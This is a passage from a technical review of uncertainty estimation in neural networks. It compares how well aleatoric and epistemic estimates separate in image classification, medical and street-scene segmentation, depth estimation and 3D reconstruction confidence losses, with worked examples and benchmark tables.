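The best result for separation comes from ImageNet, where De Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble from scratch and applied the entropy split. The table shows the size of each correlation with the error rate. An ideal method would have 1 in the first column and 0 in the second.

| Estimate | Correlation when its own source changes | Correlation when the other source changes |
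|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.999 | 0.947 |
| Epistemic | 0.974 | 0.015 |

The epistemic estimate depends on the amount of data but not on label noise, while the aleatoric estimate depends on both. A high epistemic value from this ensemble is therefore a reason to collect more images, but more images might also help when the aleatoric value is high. Two other ways of splitting the uncertainty did worse, with correlations of 0.635 and 0.687 between the epistemic estimate and label noise.

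Correlation does not measure the size of a change. An estimate that drifts by 1 percent in step with the error rate has the same correlation as one that doubles, so a correlation of 0.947 may come from a serious leak or a slight one. The scores are also all averages over a dataset, and De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good average does not guarantee that the split is right for any single image.

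Pretraining changes the result considerably. They fine-tuned three 18-layer networks for CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights. The epistemic estimates were much smaller than in networks trained from scratch, because the predictions of networks with the same starting weights differ less. Each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the source of uncertainty that the other was meant to measure. The UDE was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for training from scratch. The ImageNet networks of Mucsányi and colleagues also started from shared pretrained weights, so their correlations may be higher than those of independently trained networks. However, most of their CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, and the correlations there were no lower.

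### Values that the entropy split cannot produce

Some of the dependence between the two estimates is arithmetic. Their sum has a fixed maximum, so the epistemic estimate must be zero when the aleatoric one reaches it, as the section on classification noted. Wimmer and colleagues (2023) criticised the split for this reason. High aleatoric values below the maximum also limit the epistemic estimate. With ten classes the maximum is 2.30, so an image with an aleatoric value of 2.0 can have an epistemic value of at most 0.30, however little the network knows about it. This may be one reason why the epistemic estimate fell when de Jong and colleagues shuffled all the labels.

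The two estimates are also restricted at the confident end of the scale. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out which pairs of values can occur with a limited number N of ensemble members or dropout passes. Suppose five members classify an image and the aleatoric value is exactly zero, so every member is certain. The epistemic value is 0 if they all agree and 0.50 if they split four to one, and no value in between is possible.

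A smaller epistemic value above zero requires at least one member to split its probability between classes, and that spread counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The next table shows a case where four members give all their probability to the same class and the fifth gives some to another.

| Fifth member's probability for the other class | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
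| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 100 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.186 | 57 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34 percent |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 22 percent |

For these levels of total uncertainty, no other arrangement of five members gives a larger epistemic share. Christensen and colleagues prove this for two classes and conjecture it for more, with supporting simulations. The largest possible epistemic share falls as the members become more confident. At the total uncertainty in the last row, 0.014, the maximum is 22 percent with five members and 55 percent with fifty.

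The forbidden pairs all have an aleatoric value of at most log(2)/N for an ensemble of N members, which is 0.139 for five members and 0.014 for fifty. Below that limit, the two values cannot vary independently. Small ensembles are often in this range. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mucsányi and colleagues, an ensemble of five trained on all the data had an average aleatoric value of 0.084.

However, the limit cannot explain most of the correlations in their benchmark. It is 0.023 for the Kendall and Gal classifier with 30 passes and 0.0007 for several other methods, which used 1,000 samples. These methods' estimates were still highly correlated.

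### Epistemic collapse in large networks

The low ceiling for confident predictions also bears on epistemic collapse, in which the epistemic estimate shrinks as networks grow. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) called this an "epistemic uncertainty hole" and found that it appears even when training data are limited. Kirsch (2025) suggested that a large network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. If each member of an ensemble acts like the average of ten independent networks, the variance between members falls to a tenth.

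Christensen and colleagues measured the effect with image classifiers of four sizes, from 4 million to 41 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. They left three of the ten classes out of training and used them as unfamiliar images. Both estimates fell as the networks grew, and the epistemic share of the total declined to about 20 percent for the largest. Larger networks give more confident predictions, so more images fall in the corner where the ceiling is low, though Christensen and colleagues do not consider this the only cause.

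Larger networks were nevertheless better at detecting the left-out classes. An epistemic estimate can shrink and still rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones, so collapse is most damaging when someone compares values between networks or uses a fixed threshold. Still, the aleatoric estimate was often the better detector here too. Lost detail might explain that advantage with corrupted photographs, but these images were not blurred or noisy.

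Adding members increased the epistemic share and improved detection, but it did not clearly reduce the entanglement. Much of the increase in the share came from estimation bias. Mutual information computed from a few samples is too low on average, because their mean lies closer to them than the true mean does. After a standard correction, the average epistemic estimate was mostly flat once there were at least as many members as classes.

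### Rescaling the two parts separately

If an ensemble gets the proportions wrong, one remedy is to adjust them after training. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a constant so that the stated probabilities match the observed accuracy. Applied to an ensemble's averaged prediction, it raises or lowers all the uncertainty together. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants instead:

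p = average over members m of softmax( [ (1 − c₂) · f̄ + c₂ · f_m ] / c₁ )

Here f_m are the logits of member m, and f̄ is the mean of the logits over all members. c₁ acts as a temperature for each member and mainly controls aleatoric uncertainty. c₂ moves the members' logits away from their mean or toward it, which mainly changes epistemic uncertainty. The method picks the pair of constants that maximizes the likelihood of the labels in a held-out set, and it requires only the members' outputs.

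Suppose two members give logit gaps of 1 and 3 between two classes. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the gaps become 0 and 4. The epistemic part of the entropy split rises from 0.050 to 0.180, while the aleatoric part barely changes, from 0.387 to 0.392. For an image where both members give a gap of 2, the gaps and both parts of the split stay the same. A single temperature cannot change the first image's prediction and leave the second's unchanged, because it would adjust both in the same direction.

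The method's largest published gains are in text classification, where it reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15 percent and the number of classes needed to cover the right answer by up to 20 percent, compared with the best existing calibration methods. On most of the text datasets, a rescaled ensemble of five also beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of fifty, using a tenth of the computation per prediction. Heiss and colleagues also tested image classifiers on CIFAR and on datasets of digits and clothing.

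Heiss and colleagues also compared ensembles trained on 10 percent of the data with ensembles trained on all of it, for six text datasets. With more data, the epistemic estimate of the rescaled ensembles of fifty fell on all six datasets and the aleatoric estimate showed no systematic decline, as the definitions require. However, this comparison varies only the amount of data. They did not report the matching test with shuffled labels, so it is unknown whether the epistemic estimate is also unaffected by label noise. The calibration data favour accurate total predictions, and different divisions into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can often give the same total.

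### Ambiguous faces and corrupted photographs

An application may not need the two estimates to be completely independent. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) studied facial expression recognition, where people often disagree about what a face shows. Their dataset has ten votes per photograph across eight emotions. They fine-tuned five copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and applied the entropy split to the copies' predictions. Together, the copies classified 85.7 percent of the test images correctly.

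The two estimates were checked against two signals from outside the model, annotators' disagreement and image corruption. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.657 with disagreement, compared with 0.586 for the epistemic estimate. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the aleatoric estimate predicts disagreement better, but only modestly. For photographs at the strongest level of corruption, the epistemic estimate had an average detection score of 0.699, meaning that it was higher for a corrupted face than for a clean one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

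Inoshita and Ueno then used the two estimates to choose between three actions. If the epistemic estimate is above a threshold, the system rejects the image and passes it to a person. If only the aleatoric estimate is high, the system keeps the image and reports that the expression is ambiguous. Otherwise it gives its answer. Compared with a rule based on a single uncertainty score that rejected unfamiliar images at the same rate, this rule kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous but familiar faces.

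A network trained directly on the distribution of votes predicted disagreement about as well, with a correlation of 0.671, but its output did not distinguish ambiguous images from corrupted ones. When Inoshita and Ueno froze the pretrained features and sampled only the final layer, the epistemic estimate did not respond to corruption. Even with full fine-tuning, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.586 with disagreement, so using it to reject images will still reject some ambiguous faces.

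## Semantic segmentation: which estimate serves which task

A segmentation network gives every pixel its own class probabilities, so the entropy split produces three maps per image instead of three numbers. If the split works, each map should be the best one for a different task:

- The aleatoric map should be high where annotators disagree about the label.
- The epistemic map should be higher for images unlike the training data.
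- The total should match how often the network is wrong, because a pixel can be wrong for either reason.

Checking the aleatoric map requires several labels for the same pixel. Some medical datasets have them because several doctors outlined the same tumour or organ. The usual reference is the variance of their labels at each pixel. With four annotators, this variance is 0 where all agree, 0.19 where one differs and 0.25 where they split evenly. The correlation between the reference and the uncertainty map over all pixels measures how well the two match. Kendall and Gal had only one label per pixel, so they could not make this comparison.

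### One score for a whole image

Detecting an unfamiliar image requires one score per image, usually the average uncertainty over all pixels. This average tends to be higher for larger objects, because most uncertainty lies along borders and larger objects have longer borders. If an image of 128 by 128 pixels contains one round object, and each border pixel has an entropy of 0.5 while every other pixel has none, the average is 0.0019 for a radius of 10 pixels and 0.0058 for a radius of 30, although the border pixels are equally uncertain in both cases. *VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect on lung scans, where the summed uncertainty rose with the size of the object and dividing by the size removed the correlation.

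They tried two alternatives. One slides a window, 10 pixels wide in each direction, over the image and keeps the highest total uncertainty. The other averages the uncertainty of only the pixels above a threshold, so its score can fall when every pixel becomes more uncertain. With a threshold of 0.7, pixels of 0.9 and 0.65 give a score of 0.9, but adding 0.06 to both brings the second pixel over the threshold and lowers the score to 0.835.

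*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, using dropout to produce the uncertainty maps. The plain average was close to guessing on six of the ten pairs. Separate averages over each predicted class, excluding the background, were among the best scores. The plain average ranked last at finding badly segmented images.

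The plain average distinguished malignant lung nodules from the benign ones used in training very well, partly because malignant nodules are larger. A detector that flags large nodules would score highly on this test even if it could not recognise unfamiliar inputs.

Scores computed over the predicted object cannot flag an object that the network misses completely. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which segments anatomical structures in CT and MRI scans, averages uncertainty inside each predicted structure and along its boundary. A missed structure has no predicted region to average over, so the paper counts these cases separately as undetectable failures.

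### Separation in simulated and real images

Kahl and colleagues checked each estimate on its own task and on the other one's. They used three kinds of data:

- **Simulated shapes.** Blurred borders and three simulated annotators supplied the ambiguity, and new shapes, colours and positions supplied the unfamiliar images.
- **Lung scans.** They used 901 nodules that four radiologists had all outlined. In one version the unfamiliar nodules had a different texture, and in the other they were malignant.
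- **Street scenes.** The network trained on images from a computer game and met real photographs as unfamiliar images. To create ambiguity, the researchers randomly relabelled five classes, such as car and road, a third of the time.

The table shows results for an ensemble of five. The match with annotators is measured as a correlation. The detection score is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The detection score uses the highest-scoring window.

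| Data | Match with annotators, aleatoric | Match with annotators, epistemic | Detection, aleatoric | Detection, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shapes | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Lung, new texture | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Lung, malignant | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Street scenes | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

On the simulated shapes, each estimate is clearly better at its own task, though even there the result depends on the training data. The detection scores in the first row come from a test in which the familiar images were blurred and the unfamiliar ones were sharp. When the training data contained no ambiguity, the aleatoric estimate detected unfamiliar shapes about as well as the epistemic one, scoring 0.94 against 0.95.

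On the lung scans, the two estimates match the annotators' disagreement almost equally well. They also detect malignant nodules equally well, but this result depends on how the map is converted to a score. With threshold-based scoring, the aleatoric estimate falls to 0.53 and the epistemic one to 0.75. A researcher could therefore report either good separation or none from the same maps.

The ensemble's epistemic estimate works on street scenes, but dropout's does not. The latter scored 0.46 with the window and 0.51 with the sum over all pixels, which is no better than guessing, while dropout's aleatoric estimate scored 0.68 with the sum. Kendall and Gal's 2017 proposal also sampled with dropout, but applied it throughout the network, whereas here it acted only at the end of each branch.

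Stochastic segmentation networks, which put correlated noise on the logits, had the best aleatoric match on street scenes (0.70) because they marked whole relabelled regions and not just borders. On lung scans with the texture split, their epistemic estimate matched the annotators better than their aleatoric one (0.64 against 0.59).

Kahl and colleagues found total uncertainty best for calibration and the epistemic estimate best for detecting unfamiliar images, as theory predicts. For finding badly segmented images, the epistemic estimate worked better on lung images and the aleatoric estimate on street images. Ensembles were the most reliable method overall. Test-time augmentation, which runs flipped and noisy copies of an image through one network, was often an adequate substitute that took less compute.

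Later results on other organs also show partial separation of the two uncertainties. Jebril, Pinetz and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, used eye photographs, each labelled by seven annotators. The correlation with annotator disagreement was 0.62 for the aleatoric map and 0.52 for the epistemic map with dropout, and 0.62 and 0.41 with an ensemble. Their own method searches for weights that still fit the training data but change the prediction, and it raised the correlations to 0.80 and 0.73. They count both as improvements, but an epistemic map that follows annotator disagreement this closely is hard to tell apart from an aleatoric one.

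### Nineteen combinations

The Kendall and Gal method models the noise and the weights together, but Kahl and colleagues tested models of one or the other. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, combined them. They used four ways of modelling the noise:

- an ordinary softmax network, with no separate noise model
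- a stochastic segmentation network
- a probabilistic U-Net, which turns six random numbers into a different segmentation on each draw
- a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a segmentation step by step

They paired each of these with five ways of handling the weights: a single set, dropout, an ensemble of five, and two versions of SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights saved late in training. This left 19 combinations, because a softmax network with a single set of weights gives only one prediction and its uncertainty can't be split. For each set of weights, they averaged over the noise draws before applying the entropy split.

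The data were 15,096 slices of lung CT scans, 2,260 slices of MRI scans of tumours behind the nose, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Four or five specialists had drawn outlines on each image. For the lungs and tumours, the researchers made unfamiliar images by adding blur, noise or simulated scanner faults. For the eyes, they used photographs from two other cameras. They repeated every experiment five times.

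To measure separation, they compared the estimate that theory recommends for a task with one that it does not. If the recommended estimate scores U_c and the other scores U_i, their measure is

Δ = s · (arctan(U_c / U_i) − π/4) / (π/4)

where s is 1 if a high score is good and −1 if a low score is good, as with calibration error. Δ is zero when the two estimates do equally well and positive when the recommended one wins. For example, detection scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give a Δ of 0.25.

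The recommended estimate performed best in most cases. The next table gives the average rank of each of the 19 combinations over the three tasks, where 1 is the best. Performance ranks use the recommended estimate for each task, and separation ranks use Δ.

| Noise model and weights | Performance: lung | Performance: tumour | Performance: eye | Separation: lung | Separation: tumour | Separation: eye |
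|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ensemble | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Stochastic segmentation network, ensemble | 7.9 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Probabilistic U-Net, ensemble | 8.4 | 12.6 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Diffusion, ensemble | 3.7 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Softmax, dropout | 10.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| Stochastic segmentation network, dropout | 10.1 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 9.9 |
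| Stochastic segmentation network, single set of weights | 15.7 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 6.7 |

The softmax ensemble has the best performance rank on tumours and eyes, and the second best on lungs, behind the diffusion ensemble. It also has the best separation rank on all three datasets. Ranks do not show how large the gaps are, so a method in fifth place may be nearly as good as the one in first place.

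The stochastic segmentation network with dropout is the combination most like Kendall and Gal's classifier. It also puts Gaussian noise on the logits, but the noise can be correlated across pixels. Its separation ranks are near or below the middle. Replacing its noise model with an ordinary softmax improved the separation rank on lungs and tumours and the performance rank on tumours and eyes.

### Whether a separate noise model is worth adding

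An ordinary softmax network already learns from its labels how often annotators disagree, and the tasks in this comparison use only the average prediction for each pixel. A correlated noise model can also produce several complete outlines that a radiologist might plausibly draw, but averaging them discards that advantage. Christensen and colleagues therefore conclude that an ensemble of softmax networks is sufficient unless the application needs several plausible outlines.

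The choice of weights matters more. Ensembles were far better than the other methods at detecting unfamiliar images. Without an ensemble, detection quality also depended on the noise model, which should not affect an epistemic estimate. Christensen and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks differ more than samples from one training run, so less of the epistemic uncertainty ends up in the aleatoric estimate. Dropout was slightly better than the other methods that need only one training run, so it remains a reasonable choice when training an ensemble is impractical.

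Epistemic collapse affected every combination with sampled weights. The average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric part and did little to improve calibration. Scaling the epistemic part by a constant before adding it did not help. The collapse was worst for softmax networks, though they still ranked best.

### How far the tests can be trusted

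Christensen and colleagues criticise Kahl and colleagues' study for its artificial street labels. A simple rule that gives each relabelled class a third of the probability would reproduce that ambiguity perfectly, whereas real ambiguity depends on the details of the image. For stochastic segmentation networks with a single set of weights, Kahl and colleagues treated differences between noise draws as aleatoric and the remaining entropy as epistemic. Christensen and colleagues also object to this split. In their experiments, models without sampled weights showed no consistent separation under either labelling, and they know of no theory that supports applying the split to such models.

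They acknowledge that their measure Δ does not capture statistical dependence between the two estimates, and that the entropy split, the capacity of the network or the nature of the task can all change its value. They therefore trust comparisons between combinations on the same data more than the values themselves. Because Δ depends only on a ratio, scores of 0.3 and 0.2 give the same value as 0.9 and 0.6, so a poor method can appear to separate the two estimates well.

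Some of the unfamiliar images are also noisy, which makes the distinction the test relies on less clear. As with the corrupted ImageNet photographs, added noise should raise a correct aleatoric estimate too, and Δ would count that against the method. Scans with motion artefacts are an example, since they are both unfamiliar and hard to read. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026) found that uncertainty rose with the severity of these artefacts.

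Annotator disagreement is an imperfect reference too, because a radiologist who always draws generous outlines adds disagreement even on a clear scan. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) models each annotator's bias and variability separately from the ambiguity of the image.

The choice of cases also changes the reference. Both comparisons used the same public collection of lung scans, but Kahl and colleagues kept only nodules that all four radiologists had outlined, so most of the disagreement was at the borders. Christensen and colleagues included slices in which up to three radiologists had outlined nothing, and there the radiologists mostly disagreed about whether a nodule was present.

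All three datasets in the larger comparison are medical and cropped around the object of interest, which makes segmentation easier than in a full scan. For driving scenes, *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) compared 39 configurations of dropout, augmented copies, earlier video frames and mixtures of these with a single network that made one prediction. Sampling often improved the detection of unfamiliar objects by more than 10 percent. But when the network also had to tell individual cars and people apart, the single prediction was usually as good or better for finding badly segmented images. No configuration was best across datasets and network designs, and the paper suggests starting with the single network where errors are not critical.

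## Depth, 3D reconstruction and object detection

A depth camera or laser scanner measures the true depth for most pixels, so researchers can compare a depth network's uncertainty with its actual error without needing annotators' disagreement as a stand-in. This comparison is a good test of the total uncertainty but a weaker test of whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts differ, because the measured error contains both.

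### Depth from a single photograph

Kendall and Gal trained their depth networks on a few hundred photographs. Researchers now usually start from a large pretrained model such as Depth Anything V2, which learned from synthetic images with exact depths and from a huge collection of photographs that a bigger network had labelled. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, fine-tuned it to predict distances in metres and added an uncertainty estimate in five ways:

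- a variance head with the Gaussian NLL
- a learned confidence, trained with the loss that the 3D reconstruction models described below also use
- dropout with ten passes
- ten depth heads on one shared trunk, with each training batch updating a single head
- the original photograph plus two flipped copies

None of the five combines a variance head with dropout, so the study compares the two halves of the Kendall and Gal method with each other. The test images came from NYUv2 (rooms), Cityscapes (streets), UseGeo (aerial photographs) and HOPE (household objects). For HOPE, the training images were synthetic and the test images real.

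Landgraf and colleagues count a pixel as wrong if its predicted depth is off by more than a factor of 1.25, and as uncertain if its uncertainty is above the median for its image. For the smallest of three network sizes, the last four columns of the table give the percentage of wrong pixels that are also uncertain, which would be 50% if the uncertainties were random.

| Method | RMSE, rooms (metres) | Time per image (ms) | Rooms | Streets | Aerial | Objects |
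|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 0.340 | 12.9 | | | | |
| Variance head | 0.342 | 12.9 | 84.6 | 70.6 | 23.7 | 57.5 |
| Learned confidence | 0.343 | 12.9 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Dropout | 0.422 | 128.4 | 69.2 | 52.5 | 67.2 | 56.2 |
| Ten depth heads | 0.340 | 36.5 | 70.4 | 65.4 | 46.7 | 52.8 |
| Flipped copies | 0.399 | 40.0 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

Landgraf and colleagues recommend the variance head because it is the best error detector on three of the four datasets and adds no measurable time, while dropout takes ten times as long and makes the depth estimates less accurate. However, a variance head scores better on this test if it captures the network's own mistakes as well as the noise, so the result does not show that it measures noise alone.

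The variance head did much worse than guessing on the aerial photographs. Landgraf and colleagues suspect the cause is the large distances, which make the loss values much larger. They did not adjust the training settings to compensate. On the household objects, no method did much better than guessing, even though the switch from synthetic to real images should favour an epistemic estimate.

The learned confidence also scores below 50 in several columns, and indoors it falls to 27 percent for the largest network. This may be partly an error of interpretation. Confidence is high where the prediction is reliable, but Landgraf and colleagues write that they interpret the confidences as uncertainties. If they did not invert the scale, the 27 percent would be 73 percent, about the same as for the ten depth heads. The paper also gives identical depth errors for the two larger networks with dropout,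 both indoors and on streets, which looks like a copying mistake.

### Disagreement between video frames

A robot's camera sees the same chair many times from slightly different positions, and a correct depth network would put the chair in the same place each time. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM*, use this as a cheap signal of uncertainty. Their method runs the network once per frame and then takes five steps:

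1. It groups the predicted 3D points into patches and describes each patch by a 3D Gaussian.
2. It uses the known camera position to project the patches from earlier frames into the current image.
3. It pairs old and new patches that overlap in the image.
4. It measures how far apart the two members of each pair are in 3D and keeps a running average of the squared distance.
5. It assigns this average to the pixels of the patch and adds it to the network's own variance.

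If the network puts a chair at 2 metres in one frame and at 2.5 metres in others, and the patches have the same shape, the squared distance is 0.25 square metres. Adding a variance output of 0.04 would give a total variance of 0.29, which raises the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.54 metres.

Sudhakar and colleagues trained their networks on NYUv2 and tested them on 100 videos of other rooms. The ensemble and the dropout network also had variance heads, so the dropout row below is close to the original Kendall and Gal method. The dropout network used ten passes, with dropout only in its second half. The evidential network predicts both uncertainties in one pass. The calibration error compares the predicted probability that a depth estimate is within 25 percent of the true depth with how often the estimate falls in that range.

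| Method | Average NLL | Calibration error | Energy per image for uncertainty (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head only | 4.10 | 0.24 | 10 |
| Variance head and dropout | 3.87 | 0.24 | 1,854 |
| Evidential network | 3.51 | 0.22 | 30 |
| Variance head and ensemble of ten | 1.33 | 0.17 | 1,857 |
| Variance head and frame disagreement | 1.11 | 0.13 | 61 |
| Ensemble of ten and frame disagreement | 0.96 | 0.12 | 66 |

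Adding dropout to the variance head multiplied energy use by 185 but lowered the NLL by only 0.23, while the 95 percent confidence intervals extend about 0.5 to either side of each value. The ensemble helped far more. Dropout's epistemic estimate was therefore nearly redundant on unfamiliar rooms, where such an estimate should matter.

Disagreement between frames improved every method it was added to. Combined with the variance head, it gave a lower calibration error than the ensemble with 3 percent of the energy, though their NLL intervals overlap. The method in the last row uses so little energy because it runs a different ensemble member on each frame instead of all ten, but the device still has to store all ten networks.

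Sudhakar and colleagues do not claim that this third signal belongs to either kind of uncertainty. Predictions for the same patch can differ because the lighting changed, a different network made them, or the new view contains more information.

The signal is also limited by the range of depths the network predicts. If a network places everything between 2 and 3 metres, its predictions for different frames can differ by at most a metre, even if the true distance is 100 metres. On driving and forest scenes, the networks had almost no accurate pixels, yet the ensemble's uncertainty stayed far too low with or without the frame comparison. The method also assumes a static scene, and it adds no information about a surface that the camera has seen only once.

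The comparison needs only predicted depths, so it works with a model that is already trained. On Depth Anything V2, without retraining, its calibration error was 0.14, compared with 0.23 for an earlier version that stored individual points instead of patches. Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, also avoid retraining, but they need only one image. They compare its depth map with that of a flipped or altered copy, compute the gradient of the difference with respect to the network's internal features, and use the size of the gradient at each pixel as the uncertainty. They found that, for a network with a variance head, this also improves on the predicted variance.

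### The confidence loss

The most widespread relative of the Kendall and Gal loss is now in 3D reconstruction. *DUSt3R* (2023) introduced a network that takes two photographs of a scene and outputs a 3D point for every pixel of both, all in the coordinates of the first camera. It also outputs a confidence C for every pixel. If e is the distance between the predicted and the true point, the loss for one pixel is

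L = C · e − α log C

where α is a fixed constant. As in the losses for a variance head, the log term stops the network from avoiding the penalty for errors, here by setting the confidence low everywhere, and no labels for confidence are necessary.

The slope of the loss with respect to C is e − α/C, which is zero at

C = α / e

The best confidence is therefore inversely proportional to the error. If α is 0.2, an error of 0.1 calls for a confidence of 2, and an error of 0.02 calls for a confidence of 10. To compare this with the Laplace loss from the section on the variance output, write b = α/C and substitute:

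L = α · (e/b + log b) − α log α

The part in brackets is the Laplace loss with scale b. The added constants do not move the minimum, so the two losses are equivalent. The confidence C equals α/b, so a user who knows α can recover the scale as b = α/C.

The Laplace loss treats e as the size of an error along a line, but here e is a distance in 3D space. A 3D density that falls off as exp(−e/b) has a log term of 3 log b instead of log b, because the volume that the probability must fill grows with the cube of b. Minimizing the loss then gives b = α/(3C). The average distance under this density is 3b, or α/C, which is the same average error as in the one-dimensional version. The two versions differ in how errors scatter around that average, with tiny distances being the most likely in the one-dimensional version but rare in the 3D version.

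DUSt3R also computes the confidence C as 1 plus an exponential, which keeps it above 1, so the uncertainty α/C can never exceed α. Before computing the error, DUSt3R divides both the predicted and the true points by their average distance from the first camera, so α is a fraction of the size of the scene. With α = 0.2 and an average distance of 3 metres, the largest uncertainty the network can express is 0.6 metres. With this limit, loss attenuation never gives a hard pixel less weight than plain regression would, and it gives good pixels more. According to *DUSt3R*, the limit forces the network to extrapolate in difficult areas, such as those that only one of the cameras can see.

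Later models kept the loss. *Grounding Image Matching in 3D with MASt3R* (2024) uses it but no longer rescales the prediction when the training data has known real-world scale, so the model has to get absolute size right. *Fast3R* (2025), which processes many images at once, suggests that the weighting probably helps because the labels are noisy. Laser scans often miss glass and thin structures, and errors in the estimated camera positions shift the labels relative to the image. *VGGT* (2025), a network of 1.2 billion weights that reconstructs a scene in about 0.2 seconds, predicts depth maps and 3D points with a confidence for each. Its successor, *VGGT-Ω* (2026), keeps the same loss for depth.

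### Who gets the credit

The papers credit the loss to different sources. DUSt3R cites an earlier work for the log term, and *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies that work as ConfNet, a 2018 network by Wan and colleagues. *LoRA3D* (2024) also credits Wan and colleagues, who designed their loss for classification. VGGT follows DUSt3R but calls the formula "the aleatoric-uncertainty loss" and describes its output as aleatoric uncertainty. That label fits the mathematics, since Kendall and Gal had used the Laplace version of the loss for depth a year before ConfNet.

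VGGT's "uncertainty map" has a misleading name, however. The map multiplies the error in the loss, so a large value marks a reliable pixel, and the paper notes that the map is proportional to confidence after training. Using it as a variance would treat the most reliable pixels as the most uncertain. In *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026), Hillemann and colleagues convert the confidence into a quantity that grows with uncertainty before comparing it with the errors.

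Some systems need only the ranking of the uncertainty values. *AREA3D* (Xu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses VGGT's confidence as a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty to decide where a camera should go next. A new viewpoint can reduce aleatoric uncertainty because it changes the input, as a better sensor does. Choosing views from the confidence map alone, rather than at random, made images rendered from the reconstruction closer to real ones in three of four rooms, by the usual measure of image quality.

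### An audit of seven models

Other systems need the confidence values to have the correct magnitude. Some discard every point whose confidence is below a fixed threshold, which works only if a given confidence corresponds to the same level of error in every scene. Others convert the confidence into a standard deviation and use that to weight the points.

Deng and colleagues tested whether this is justified. They took seven published models, froze their weights, and ran them on short video clips from 13 datasets of rooms, streets, objects and synthetic scenes. Most models have two outputs to check, depth and 3D points, which gave 168 combinations of model, dataset and output, with about 28 billion pixels. They converted each confidence to an uncertainty, α/C, and measured four things:

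- **Ranking:** whether pixels with higher uncertainty have larger errors, as a rank correlation
- **Level:** the average ratio of the actual error to the stated uncertainty, which should be 1
- **Slope:** how fast the error grows as the stated uncertainty grows, which should also be 1
- **Coverage:** how often the true point lies inside an interval that should contain it, for example, 90 percent of the time

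The next table gives medians over the datasets. The level columns compare the least and the most confident pixels.

| Model | Rank correlation within images | Level, least confident | Level, most confident | Slope | Coverage of 90 percent intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 0.49 | 1.26 | 3.22 | 0.70 | 71 percent |
| MonST3R | 0.47 | 1.67 | 3.19 | 0.76 | 50 percent |
| MASt3R | 0.39 | 2.14 | 15.24 | 0.30 | 29 percent |
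| CUT3R | 0.45 | 1.99 | 7.62 | 0.50 | 40 percent |
| St4RTrack | 0.31 | 2.31 | 6.08 | 0.40 | 40 percent |
| StreamVGGT | 0.43 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 90 percent |
| VGGT | 0.21 | 0.69 | 3.67 | 0.42 | not reported |

Of the four, only ranking did well. The median correlation within images was 0.43, and 166 of the 168 combinations reached the pass mark of only 0.10. In half of the combinations, however, the correlation was negative on more than 8 percent of the images, so the more confident predictions on those images tended to be less accurate.

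The stated uncertainties were the wrong size nearly everywhere. The median combination was off by a factor of 2.4, and by 2.8 for the five models that learned from measured depths. For those five, Deng and colleagues sorted each combination's pixels into bins by confidence, and all 1,224 bins that failed the test were overconfident. The median slope was 0.65, so when the stated uncertainty halves, the actual error falls by only about 36 percent. Uncertainty is therefore most understated for the most confident points, which are the ones a user keeps when filtering by confidence.

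StreamVGGT looks well calibrated in the table because it was trained on another network's predictions and scored against those same predictions. Against measured depths, it was also overconfident, by 2.47 for the least confident pixels and 3.35 for the most confident. VGGT's α was not available, so Deng and colleagues used the default value. This makes VGGT's level unreliable but does not affect its ranking or slope.

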